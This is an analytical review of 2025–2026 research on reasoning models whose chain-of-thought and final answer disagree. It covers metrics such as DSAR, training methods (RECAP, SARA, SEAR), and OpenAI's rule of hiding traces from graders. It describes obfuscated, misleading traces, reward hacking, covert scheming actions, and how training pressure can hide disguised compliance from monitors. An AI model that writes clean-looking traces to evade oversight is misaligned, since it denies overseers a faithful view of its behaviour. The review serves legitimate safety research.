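*Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer: leaks, where harmful reasoning precedes a safe-looking answer, and escapes, where the reasoning looks harmless but the answer is harmful. An answer-only reward penalises escapes if the grader recognises the harm, but misses leaks completely.

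The two failures also expose different people to harmful content. The user always sees the final answer, so an escape reaches them directly. A harmful trace reaches the user only if the developer displays it. It may also reach external tools that receive the model's full output, or staff who read logs, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its traces. In one example from Li and colleagues, a user asked GLM-Z1-9B about poisoning someone's food. The model went through practical considerations, including how to avoid detection, but then refused and recommended a crisis hotline, so a user who saw only the answer would have found nothing wrong.

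Li and colleagues scored 15 reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two judges rated every trace and every answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe violation) on 20 safety principles. Traces scored worse than answers on average for all 15 models, but the largest gap, for Gemini-Pro-3.1, was only 0.0278 points. If a trace scores 4 on one principle where the answer scores 1, and their other scores match, the gap for that prompt is 0.15. An average of 0.0278 could therefore come from a serious mismatch on nearly one prompt in five, or from trivial differences on all of them. By the researchers' count, three weak models, DeepMath-Zero-7B and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, account for most of the severe cases.

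Other benchmarks suggest that traces and answers usually agree. *SafeRBench* (2025) reports a correlation of about −0.95 between how well the trace identifies the user's intent and how risky the answer is. That correlation seems to compare whole models, so the trace and answer could still differ in individual outputs. *SoSBench* (2025), which tests models on hazardous scientific requests, found that more reasoning effort made answers safer but did not make the reasoning safer.

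Graders are also less reliable on reasoning traces than on final answers. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which established safety classifiers performed as much as 20 points worse on traces, which mix harmful content with harmless mentions of dangerous subjects. Some of the apparent gap between traces and answers may therefore be grading error.

### Measuring the mismatch in single outputs

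Researchers had raised this problem by 2025, when Zheng and colleagues built the benchmark *Beyond Safe Answers* to test whether reasoning models are truly aware of risks. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, cite it among several works on inconsistent reasoning and answers. (They are a different group from the one behind *Style Over Substance*.) Their own contribution is a metric, the Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate, or DSAR, which compares the trace and the answer within each output:

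- r = 1 if the trace contains at least one safety-aware sentence, or if a guard model judges the whole trace safe; otherwise r = 0
- s = 1 if the guard model judges the final answer safe; otherwise s = 0
- DSAR = the percentage of outputs to harmful prompts in which r and s differ

A sentence is safety-aware if it identifies the request as harmful and uses that as a reason to refuse, stop or redirect. A sentence that only mentions that something is illegal doesn't qualify. The judge gpt-oss-safeguard-20b checks each sentence, and Qwen3Guard grades the whole trace and the answer.

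Despite its name, DSAR measures only whether a model's reasoning and final answer disagree. It doesn't test whether the model intends to deceive anyone. It also counts harmful reasoning followed by a harmful answer as consistent, so a model that complied with every harmful request could have a perfect score of zero.

Zhou and colleagues tested five models on the 313 harmful prompts of StrongReject and on 500 harmful queries from a dataset called SafeChain. They ran each test twice, once with ordinary prompting and once in a harder version where the model had to continue a reasoning trace that began with text leaning toward compliance. Each cell of the table gives the percentage for ordinary prompting first, then the percentage for the harder version. "DS" marks models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

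| Model | Prompts | Traces with a safety-aware sentence | Safe answers | DSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | StrongReject | 89.1 → 52.1 | 99.4 → 97.4 | 5.8 → 37.4 |
| Gemma4-8B | SafeChain | 63.6 → 29.0 | 72.4 → 65.6 | 20.8 → 31.2 |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | StrongReject | 49.8 → 39.3 | 53.0 → 50.2 | 23.6 → 28.8 |
| DS-LLaMA3-8B | SafeChain | 26.2 → 11.6 | 57.2 → 56.8 | 22.4 → 26.2 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | StrongReject | 90.7 → 53.4 | 99.4 → 87.9 | 2.6 → 33.2 |
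| DS-Qwen3-8B | SafeChain | 56.6 → 22.2 | 79.8 → 61.2 | 15.0 → 34.4 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | StrongReject | 65.8 → 32.9 | 61.0 → 53.7 | 26.2 → 25.6 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | SafeChain | 33.8 → 13.4 | 64.0 → 59.8 | 20.2 → 22.0 |
| GPT-oss-20B | StrongReject | 99.0 → 97.8 | 100 → 98.7 | 0.0 → 1.6 |
| GPT-oss-20B | SafeChain | 83.2 → 77.6 | 91.0 → 83.4 | 5.8 → 10.8 |

Under ordinary prompting, the mismatch ranged from none to about a quarter of outputs. Zhou and colleagues write that the harder version raised it for all models, but in their figures it fell slightly for DS-Qwen2-14B on StrongReject. GPT-oss-20B was by far the most consistent, although the judge that looked for safety-aware sentences belongs to the same model family.

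The paper describes harmful reasoning with a safe answer as the more common mismatch, and Gemma4-8B's results in the harder StrongReject test support this. Only 2.6% of its answers were unsafe, so at least 34.8% of its outputs must have combined harmful reasoning with a safe answer.

For DS-Qwen2-14B on ordinary StrongReject prompts, mismatches were more often safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer. The survey's percentages correspond to 206 traces that counted as safe because they had a safety-aware sentence, 191 safe answers and 82 mismatches. At least 49 of those mismatches must have been traces that counted as safe followed by unsafe answers. Human raters checked the method on 100 outputs from the same model and test, where the automated labels gave 13 cases of harmful reasoning with a safe answer and five of the reverse. That sample probably wasn't typical, because 76% of its answers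 were safe, against 61% in the survey.

### One cautious sentence makes a trace safe

The rule for grading traces may explain many of those 49 cases. It counts a trace as safe if it contains a single safety-aware sentence, even if the model spends the next 50 sentences planning the harm. If the answer is then harmful, the metric records safe reasoning with an unsafe answer, although the reasoning led to that answer. If the answer is a refusal, the metric records no mismatch, and the harmful trace goes uncounted. The rule can therefore make DSAR too high or too low.

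*HarmThoughts* gives some idea of how often harmful traces contain cautious remarks. Kakkar and colleagues labelled all 56,931 sentences in 1,018 traces from four open-weight models. Earlier annotators had marked every trace as harmful or partly harmful. The traces average 56 sentences, nearly five of which acknowledge a risk, refer to a rule or suggest a safer alternative. Many of those sentences wouldn't meet the stricter definition of safety awareness, since they mention a danger without acting on it, but a trace needs only one that does to qualify.

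The percentage of traces with a safety-aware sentence has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out harmless traces that never mention a danger. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a user asks how to keep people of other races, ages and genders from talking to him. The model never states in its trace that it should refuse, but it steers the whole discussion toward including others. DSAR counts this trace as safe because the guard model finds no harm in it, but the narrower percentage excludes it.

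Kakkar and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that a safer output can hide worse reasoning. They found seven requests for which two models' outputs had different safety labels. In two of the seven, the output labeled safer had a larger share of harmful reasoning sentences, 62.5% against 41.7% in one case.

Seven requests is a very small sample, and the direction of the result is also doubtful. The comparison treats a label of 1.0 as safer than 0.5, but elsewhere in the paper 1.0 means a full jailbreak and 0.5 a partial one. If the labels mean the same here, the more harmful output also had the more harmful reasoning in both cases, which is unremarkable. The original labels also described the reasoning traces rather than the final answers. None of this involved reinforcement learning, so it can't show how a reward affects a policy.

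### Harmful reasoning without any safety reward

Zhou and colleagues attribute the mismatch to rewards that cover only the final answer. Their survey can't establish this, because three of the five models are distilled. Developers made those three by supervised fine-tuning on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning for safety at that stage. The distilled models might have learned the mismatch from R1, but DeepSeek says R1's safety reward covered the trace as well as the answer.

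As a second piece of evidence, Zhou and colleagues compared the models' internal representations of 300 harmful and 300 benign prompts at two points, just before the reasoning begins and just before the answer begins. In a two-dimensional projection, the distance between the centres of the two groups grew from 18.6 to 49.6 in DS-LLaMA3-8B, from 8.5 to 59.1 in DS-Qwen2-14B and from 15.2 to 64.1 in GPT-oss-20B. The models seem to distinguish harmful requests from benign ones more sharply when they are about to answer than when they are about to reason.

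Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a sign of an answer-only reward, but two of the three models are distilled. The third, GPT-oss-20B, shows the same pattern with a DSAR of zero on ordinary StrongReject prompts. Measuring one model before and after answer-only training would be a better test.

Training on harmless subjects is another possible explanation. In their ICLR paper *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) studied models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The original chat models complied with fewer than 5% of StrongReject's harmful requests. After reasoning training, they complied with 60% to 95%, without any attempt by the user to trick them.

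When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model wrote in its reasoning trace that this was a serious crime, then speculated that the user might be a security professional and supplied the plan. Other traces treat the request as hypothetical or as material for a story. Models justified complying in such ways in 20% to 60% of the harmful requests they fulfilled, depending on the model. In more than 85% of those cases, the model had still identified the request as harmful in its trace.

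Yong and Bach found this in models trained only by supervised fine-tuning, models trained only by reinforcement learning, and one trained by both. They found none of the usual excuses in the s1.1 models' training data. Their analysis of s1.1-7B suggests that reasoning training made the model generally more compliant, and that its excuses lowered its internal estimate of how harmful the request was. When they artificially raised that estimate, the model began refusing again. *Safety Tax* (2025) also reports that reasoning training made a model less safe, raising its harmfulness score from 16.7 to 60.4 before any new safety training.

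In the cases that Yong and Bach counted, the final answer was harmful too, so the trace and the answer mostly agreed. Developers then put this kind of model through safety training. The model may begin that training with a habit of reasoning its way toward compliance, and if the reward depends only on the final answer, the model can earn it by changing only that answer. The reward would then leave in place harmful reasoning that existed before the training.

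Some methods make the reasoning safer without using a reward. Yong and Bach added as few as 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data of s1.1-7B, and the model then refused over 95% of requests on safety benchmarks while keeping its reasoning performance. Li and colleagues instead adjusted models' internal activations during text generation, whenever those activations looked closer to the ones from unsafe examples than to the ones from safe examples. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, this cut unsafe traces and answers by 41% on average, and the model kept 97.7% of its accuracy on general benchmarks.

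### What answer-only training does to the trace

The most direct evidence comes from *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen et al., 2025), which introduced a training method called RECAP. The researchers first observed that a model's reasoning tends to continue in the direction it started. When they began a 32-billion-parameter distilled model's reasoning with the opening of a much less safe model's trace, the distilled model's share of safe answers on StrongReject fell from 72% to 35%. Before safety training, then, the trace and the answer were closely linked.

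RECAP trains the policy to recover from bad openings in its reasoning. For half of the safety prompts, the trace begins with text from another model. This text leans toward complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The policy writes the rest and is updated only on what it wrote. The reward depends only on the prompt and the final answer. To earn it, the policy must reject the opening's approach before it answers, but the reward is the same whether it does so early or late.

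Peng and colleagues ran joint RL on 1,000 harmful prompts, 1,000 harmless prompts that tend to draw refusals, and 3,000 mathematics problems. They trained with DAPO, a GRPO variant that discards a prompt when all its rollouts fail or all do well. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first two columns give the percentage of safe answers, the third gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts answered helpfully, and the last gives the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

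| Training | StrongReject | StrongReject, harmful opening | XSTest | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 45.1 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Plain DAPO | 96.8 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 93.7 |
| RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.9 | 93.7 |

Plain answer-only training made the model much safer but less helpful on harmless prompts, while RECAP avoided that loss. The bad openings were essential to RECAP. When the researchers supplied safe openings instead, the policy did worse than with plain DAPO, probably because it could earn the reward by continuing reasoning that was already safe.

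These scores cover final answers only. Peng and colleagues also report that RECAP-trained models reconsider unsafe reasoning partway through more often than models trained with plain DAPO, which suggests that some of the recovery happens in the trace. But a model can also recover in the answer alone. When they replaced the entire trace with harmful text and let the model write only the answer, the RECAP-trained Llama model still answered safely 98.1% of the time, compared with 70.3% after plain DAPO. This is a valuable defence against an attacker who controls the trace, but it also means that the policy has learned to give safe answers even when the reasoning before them is harmful.

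Zhou and colleagues also measured the traces. They trained two other distilled models with RECAP, using 2,000 prompts and no mathematics, to compare it with their own method, SARA, which rewards the trace as well as the answer. They also ran answer-only training without the borrowed openings. Each cell below gives the percentage of traces with a safety-aware sentence, the percentage of safe answers, and DSAR, in that order. The harder test uses StrongReject with a harmful opening, and the ordinary test uses SafeChain prompts.

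| Model | Training | Harder test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS-Qwen3-8B | None | 53.4 / 87.9 / 33.2 | 56.6 / 79.8 / 15.0 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | RECAP | 57.8 / 99.4 / 29.1 | 71.0 / 98.8 / 3.7 |
| DS-Qwen3-8B | Answer-only, no openings | 51.8 / 99.8 / 35.5 | 75.2 / 99.2 / 1.2 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | None | 32.9 / 53.7 / 25.6 | 33.8 / 64.0 / 20.2 |
| DS-Qwen2-14B | RECAP | 70.9 / 99.0 / 19.5 | 75.8 / 96.6 / 4.2 |
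| DS-Qwen2-14B | Answer-only, no openings | 53.7 / 92.7 / 34.5 | 81.6 / 96.6 / 5.4 |

In the harder test, RECAP raised the smaller model's answer safety from 87.9% to 99.4%, but its reasoning safety only from 53.4% to 57.8%. Because both rose, the result doesn't show that the reward made reasoning worse. The rise in reasoning safety is about 14 of 313 prompts and could be due to chance, though two held-out judges also found increases, of 2.9 and 8.0 points. In the larger model, reasoning safety rose nearly as much as answer safety (38 points versus 45).

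On ordinary prompts, answer-only training improved the reasoning considerably in both models, and DSAR fell to between 1% and 5%. This is consistent with the opening calculation, because a reward on the answer also discourages harmful reasoning as long as that reasoning tends to produce harmful answers. In these runs, harmful reasoning behind a safe answer was therefore mainly a problem under attack.

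The clearest sign of a growing mismatch between reasoning and answers comes from the harder test after answer-only training without borrowed openings. In the smaller model, nearly every answer became safe, but the share of traces with a safety-aware sentence barely changed. Harmful reasoning with a safe answer made up at most 33.2% of that model's outputs before training and at least 35.3% afterwards. In the larger model, it rose from at most 25.6% to at least 27.2%. These minimum increases are five to seven prompts each, too few to rule out chance. They come from answers becoming safer, and the larger model's traces also improved.

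The runs were also short, at about 60 batches per model (2,000 prompts in batches of 32), so the results don't show what a long run would do. But more training on the same reward might not reduce the remaining harmful reasoning. After RECAP, the smaller model gave a safe answer at least 98% of the time in the harder test even when its reasoning was harmful. With p_h that close to 1, an answer-only reward gives harmful and harmless reasoning almost the same score on average.

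## When the reasoning trace itself is rewarded

Once a policy refuses reliably whatever its reasoning, rewarding only the answer can't improve the reasoning. Researchers disagree about what to do next. Some reward traces in which the model recognises the danger early. Others reward the model for exploring a harmful reading of the request if it then answers safely. OpenAI's guidelines instead keep automated graders from seeing the trace, so that people can still use it as evidence.

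The disagreement is partly about what a trace is for. Cleaner text is an improvement if the goal is to keep users or outsiders from reading harmful text, however the policy learned to write it. But it may be worse for developers who read traces to find out what a model is doing, because it can look reassuring without describing the model's behaviour.

### Rewarding early recognition of harm

DeepSeek and the Qwen Team had their graders assess the trace and the answer together. SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), the method that Zhou and colleagues compared with RECAP, scores them separately. For a harmful prompt, the reward is:

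R = ½ · R_cot · (1 − k/N) + ½ · R_ans

Granite Guardian, a guard model, gives the trace and the final answer safety scores between 0 and 1, called R_cot and R_ans. N is the number of sentences in the trace, and k is the position of the first safety-aware sentence, counting from 0. If the first sentence identifies the request as harmful and turns away from it, the trace receives its full R_cot. If no sentence does, k equals N and the trace receives no reward.

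The second factor is there because the guard model alone is too lenient. Zhou and colleagues note that a trace heading towards compliance can still score about 0.3 if it contains no explicit instructions. For harmless prompts, SARA does not score the trace and rewards the final answer if it isn't a refusal.

Unlike an answer-only reward, SARA still gives a training signal once all the answers are safe. Suppose all eight rollouts in a group end in equally safe refusals. Four contain harmless reasoning and earn a total reward of 0.84 each, while the other four contain harmful reasoning and earn 0.5 each. SARA gives the first four an advantage of +1 and the others −1.

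To see which part of the reward matters, Zhou and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter DS-Qwen3 model with four versions of the reward and kept the other settings fixed. Each cell below shows three percentages: traces with a safety-aware sentence, safe answers, and outputs in which trace and answer agree (100 minus the Deceptive Safety Alignment Rate). In the harder test, each trace again begins with harmful text.

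| What the reward covers | Harder test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only (RECAP) | 57.8 / 99.4 / 70.9 | 71.0 / 98.8 / 96.3 |
| Whole trace only (R_cot) | 64.2 / 99.4 / 84.4 | 65.4 / 97.4 / 96.0 |
| Early recognition only (1 − k/N) | 71.6 / 93.3 / 81.5 | 71.4 / 87.4 / 91.8 |
| Full SARA | 75.1 / 97.4 / 85.3 | 72.8 / 95.4 / 96.4 |

On the harder test, SARA raised reasoning safety by 17 points over RECAP but lowered answer safety by two points, or about six of the 313 prompts. The trade-off looks poor on ordinary prompts, where reasoning safety rose by 1.8 points and answer safety fell by 3.4. The 14-billion-parameter model gained 6.1 points in reasoning safety on the harder test and lost 3.2 in answer safety.

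The same judge identifies safety-aware sentences for both the reward and the evaluation, so the 17-point gain isn't an independent measurement. The run that rewarded only R_cot is a fairer test because its policy never trained against that judge. Its reasoning safety was 6.4 points higher than RECAP's in the harder test but 5.6 points lower on ordinary prompts. Rewarding the trace therefore seems to help when an attacker has supplied a bad start to the reasoning, but there is little sign that it helps otherwise.

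The R_cot run also gave safe answers 99.4% of the time in the harder test, although its reward on harmful prompts was never based on the answer. Rewarding early recognition alone produced less safe answers, particularly on ordinary prompts. Evidently, a policy can write a sentence that rejects the request and still answer it.

The smaller model was more helpful after SARA than after RECAP, and SARA didn't make it refuse more. Its helpfulness score on XSTest was 88.0 after SARA and 76.0 after RECAP, and on the hard part of OR-Bench it was 91.2 and 67.0. In the larger model, the two methods were within three points of each other on both tests. But SARA's safer traces gave almost no extra protection against H-CoT, an attack that targets the model's reasoning. The smaller model answered safely 52% of the time after SARA and 50% after RECAP, and the larger one 56% after either.

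### Padding the trace, or opening with a verdict

SARA's formula depends on where the first safety-aware sentence falls as a share of the whole trace, and a policy can change that share by writing more. Take a trace with R_cot of 0.9, R_ans of 1 and k of 5. With 20 sentences, the reward is

½ · 0.9 · (1 − 5/20) + ½ = 0.84

With 100 sentences it is 0.93. The policy recognises the danger at the same point and gives the same answer, but adds 80 sentences afterwards. This example is hypothetical arithmetic, and no one has reported such a failure in a trained model.

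If a group has four rollouts with the short trace and four with the long one, and nothing else differs, the long ones get an advantage of +1. SARA's loss also weights every token in the group equally, so it doesn't dilute the update for long rollouts as the original GRPO loss does. Dividing k by a fixed number, such as 50, would remove the benefit of padding.

A fixed divisor wouldn't stop the policy from opening with a verdict. In a 20-sentence trace with the same guard scores, a policy that condemns the request in its first sentence receives 0.95, while one that considers several readings and reaches the same conclusion at k = 12 receives 0.68. The reward favours reaching a verdict before considering the request, and a stock first sentence would score highly on every harmful prompt. The separate reward on harmless prompts discourages the policy from refusing those too, and the XSTest scores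 suggest that this worked, at least in these short runs.

The main objection to SARA is that it may teach a policy to write the sentences a judge rewards. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier work on traces that became obfuscated under training pressure, but their main experiments don't test for obfuscation. In the R_cot run, rewarding the reasoning also made the answers safer, which is some evidence against a purely cosmetic change. SARA's supporters can also reply that developers sometimes want to remove harmful text from the trace itself, for instance before releasing a model whose traces anyone can read. A clean trace is useful for that purpose even if it doesn't accurately show how the model reached its answer.

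### Rewarding harmful reasoning before a safe answer

Kim, who had also led the work on TARS, and Kumar take nearly the opposite view in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026). They argue that safety-trained models refuse too often because their reasoning is a "rubber stamp" for a decision already made. In mathematics, a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. They want a model to treat a suspicious request similarly, by following the harmful interpretation far enough to judge it and then returning to a safe answer.

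They first measured how often existing models do this. Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo3-7B and GPT-OSS-20B each answered 1,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, and OpenAI's moderation service scored how harmful each trace and answer was. For all four models, most traces fell into the least harmful of five bands. When the reasoning was harmful, the answer tended to be harmful too.

This is weak evidence for rubber-stamping. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that the prompts were all harmful, and a model that understood them would also produce harmless reasoning followed by a refusal. A direct test would be to change the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Peng and colleagues did this with their borrowed openings, and safe answers became less frequent, which suggests that their model's reasoning did more than confirm a decision.

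Kim and Kumar's method, SEAR (Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning), uses two competing rewards on harmful prompts. With M as the highest harmfulness score that the moderation service gives in any category:

- the trace earns M, up to a maximum of 0.3
- the answer earns 1 − M

The cap is meant to avoid rewarding extreme content. On harmless prompts, the policy's reward is the average of helpfulness scores from GPT-5-mini and the reward model Skywork. Kim and Kumar took the 1.5-billion-parameter model from TARS's supervised warm-up and trained it with GRPO in groups of eight.

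In the first run, the researchers added the two rewards and applied the sum to every token. The answers quickly became about as safe as they could be, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, well beyond what the researchers considered useful. On harmless prompts, the reasoning also became more harmful and the answers became less helpful.

The second run excluded rollouts from the training updates if their answers already had the highest safety score. The reasoning then became less harmful during training, although the reward was meant to make it more harmful.

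The third run used process rewards, applying each reward only to the part of the rollout it scored. Reasoning tokens and answer tokens had separate advantages, each computed relative to the group's scores for that part. The model was updated only on rollouts whose answer advantage wasn't zero. Harmful reasoning increased, but not uncontrollably, and answers stayed safe.

A hypothetical group shows why crediting the trace and the answer separately matters. Harmful traces earn 0.3 and harmless traces earn 0, while safe answers earn 1 and harmful answers earn 0.2.

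| Rollouts | Trace | Answer | Sum | Advantage from sum | Process: trace | Process: answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Harmful | Safe | 1.3 | +1.22 | +1.00 | +0.58 |
| 4 | Harmless | Safe | 1.0 | +0.17 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| 2 | Harmful | Harmful | 0.5 | −1.57 | +1.00 | −1.73 |

When the trace and answer scores are summed, harmful traces have an average advantage of −0.17 because half of them lead to harmful answers. Later, when every answer is safe, only the trace scores differ, and GRPO turns that difference into a full-strength update towards harmful reasoning. Filtering out the safe answers leaves only the bottom row, from which the policy learns to avoid harmful traces.

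Process rewards give the trace in the bottom row credit for exploring and penalise the answer for failing to recover. Once all the answers in a group are equally safe, their advantages are zero and the filter drops the whole group. Dropping the group also stops training from pushing the model towards more harmful reasoning, which probably explains much of the stability.

### How much SEAR improves the trade-off

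Kim and Kumar scored each model by combining the share of attacks it resisted with the share of harmless but suspicious-looking prompts it didn't refuse. The attacks used HarmBench prompts, and the harmless prompts came from XSTest, Fortress and False-Reject. SEAR scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 for the summed reward and 0.892 for an answer-only reward. The 7-billion-parameter version of TARS scored 0.909.

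The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates, so a model can score fairly high while doing badly on one of them. A model that refused everything, with perfect safety and no compliance, would still score 0.71. Differences of two to four hundredths are therefore hard to interpret without the two underlying rates. Each 1.5-billion-parameter figure also comes from a single model, made by averaging the weights of four training runs. Kim and Kumar did the same for the baselines, which makes the comparison fair, but the scores don't show how much the individual runs varied.

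In another test, the models' traces began with harmful reasoning from a model stripped of its safety training. On ClearHarm, a set of harmful requests, SEAR's answers scored 0.901 for safety, against 0.894 for the summed reward and 0.869 for the answer-only reward. On Fortress's harmful prompts, the corresponding scores were 0.815, 0.798 and 0.769. The moderation service that supplied the training reward also judged these answers. The summed reward produced most of SEAR's improvement over answer-only training on ClearHarm, so process rewards contributed little there.

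SEAR rewards harmful text, which isn't the same as working out what an ambiguous request means. A policy could write an alarming paragraph, receive the 0.3 reward, and then refuse or answer on other grounds. Kim and Kumar argue that training one policy on both harmful and harmless prompts discourages arbitrary harmful passages, and they report that SEAR's harmful reasoning stays related to the prompt. That doesn't show that the policy uses the harmful passage when it answers. Deleting the passage and checking whether answers to ambiguous prompts get worse would test this more directly. Kim and Kumar acknowledge that other kinds of exploration might reduce over-refusal more than following the most harmful path.

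The traces themselves are another problem, particularly if the developer releases the weights. In one published example, the model works through how to blackmail someone with explicit images before it declines. A monitor that looks for harmful reasoning would also raise many more false alarms with a model trained to produce such reasoning.

### A harmful draft that training later cleans up

In *Reasoned Safety Alignment*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use harmful reasoning without rewarding it. They argue that the harm in a disguised request is hard to recognise but becomes obvious once a model starts to answer. Their models therefore write a short summary of the intended answer inside the trace, check it against safety policies, and then answer or refuse. They taught this procedure by supervised fine-tuning on about 80,000 examples, using an uncensored model to write the harmful drafts.

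In a reinforcement-learning version, Cao and colleagues rewarded both the draft and the final answer for safety. Each earned one point if Llama Guard classified it as safe, and other rewards covered format and unnecessary refusals. The drafts became highly safe even under attack, and the researchers conclude that developers could then show the traces to users.

Because Llama Guard gave the reward, two other judges that played no part in the reward also scored safety. The table gives average safety on StrongReject prompts, without an attack and under seven kinds of attack, for the version based on Qwen2.5-7B. The last two rows give the percentage of harmless prompts answered without a refusal.

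| Measure | Before training | Supervised only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.313 | 0.895 | 0.984 |
| StrongReject evaluator | 0.450 | 0.902 | 0.975 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.530 | 0.955 | 0.993 |
| XSTest, harmless | 94.4 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2 | 98.4 | 88.8 |

The held-out judges confirm most of the improvement in safety, but the effect on refusals is mixed. The policy almost stopped refusing XSTest's harmless questions, but its refusals of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks rose from 1.6% to 11.2%. For the Llama version, they rose from 0.8% to 4.0%. The average over all the harmless test sets hides this increase because it improved for both models.

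Rewarding the draft also seems to undermine its purpose. A model can recognise a disguised request from its draft only if the draft reveals what a full answer would contain. Once training has made every draft safe, the safety check has nothing harmful to find, so the policy must either have recognised the danger earlier or have learned to assume that any request that looks disguised is harmful. The second possibility would explain the extra refusals, though Cao and colleagues' results don't settle it. No part of the reward scores the content of the safety check, so a policy could also reduce the check to stock wording.

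### Keeping graders away from the trace

Developers who use the trace to supervise the model have a reason to leave it out of the reward. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its trace that it intends to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it.

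OpenAI had already made reasoning traces worth reading through deliberative alignment, a 2024 training method that teaches a model to reason about written policies before it responds. OpenAI says o3 and o4-mini can reason about its safety policies this way when they receive potentially unsafe prompts. *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) applied the method to covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. Training the two models to read and reason about an anti-scheming specification cut the rate of covert actions from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI added that these results depend on being able to read and trust the models' reasoning.

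*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, explains why rewarding the reasoning trace might make it untrustworthy. When training rewards only correct outputs, the reasoning is shaped only by how well it helps produce them. Rewarding the reasoning itself also pushes it to look a certain way, which may make the trace a less faithful account of how the model decides. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) cites experiments by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for bad reasoning went on gaming their rewards but produced harmless-looking traces.

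Keeping reasoning traces from graders takes care, because many graders are language models that read whole transcripts. OpenAI discovered that some of its graders had accidentally seen the reasoning of models it was training and later released. Its post, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, warns that a model whose reasoning affects its reward may learn to write misleading traces. OpenAI's announcement, reposted in CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis*, describes the grading as limited. OpenAI fixed the affected reward pathways and found no clear evidence that monitorability had suffered. Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, reviewed the post and mostly agreed with its analysis. Because the exposure was small and accidental, these findings don't show what would happen if a developer deliberately rewarded every trace.

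By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* was calling for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. They also recommend tuning graders to penalise models that exploit their test environments. Under these guidelines, a model would still lose reward for bad behaviour, but not for admitting to it in its reasoning trace.

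Developers who follow this rule can't use the reward to correct harmful reasoning that precedes a refusal. They can hide the trace from users and use a monitor's findings to repair the training data or the graders, but neither step makes the reasoning safe. Revising the training setup until the monitor stops flagging traces also selects for policies with clean traces, although this pressure is far weaker than that of an update after every batch.

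### Pressure that reaches the trace through the answer

In plain GRPO, training still affects the reasoning trace when the grader can't see it, because the reasoning tokens receive the same advantage as the answer. Training pressure that discourages harmful reasoning can also make the trace less candid.

Suppose a policy has begun to comply with a harmful request in disguised language. In four of eight rollouts, the trace openly describes the disguise, and two of the resulting answers are plain enough for the grader to catch. In the other four, the trace never mentions the disguise, and all four answers pass. The traces that describe the disguise get an average advantage of −0.58 and the others get +0.58, although the grader has read none of the traces.

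*Chain of Thought Monitorability* recognised that training can put some pressure on a reasoning trace even when no reward is based on it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) has since cited experimental evidence from Hadida and colleagues that supervising outputs alone can produce obfuscated reasoning, and that the obfuscation carries over to tasks the model hasn't seen.

A developer could block the direct route by crediting the answer's reward only to the answer tokens, much as SEAR does on harmful prompts. But the reward would then no longer train the policy to reason better, and because the same weights produce both parts, training the answer could still change the reasoning. Similar spillover occurred in SEAR's first run, where rewarding harmful reasoning on harmful prompts also made the reasoning on harmless prompts more harmful.

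A policy's ability to disguise its reasoning also depends on how well it can control what it writes in its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a particular word. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives success rates from 0.1% for DeepSeek-R1 to 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with most models below 10%. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers reduced this control more than tenfold.

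Pachocki and colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. This is compatible with the March result if the effect depends on the kind of training, and the March result may not hold when harmlessness is rewarded. Low control is only partly reassuring, because the test measures whether a model can change its trace when told to, and a reward can change the trace without any instruction.

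A trace can also become less informative because the model needs it less. Pachocki and colleagues found that better base models and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a written trace, and they expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (September 2026) described safety researchers' concerns that OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. These are outside observers' impressions and don't identify a cause. If they are right, keeping graders away from the trace won't restore the missing reasoning. The best argument for the rule is that it removes one source of distortion that developers control, and RECAP's results suggest that it reduces final-answer safety only slightly, if at all.

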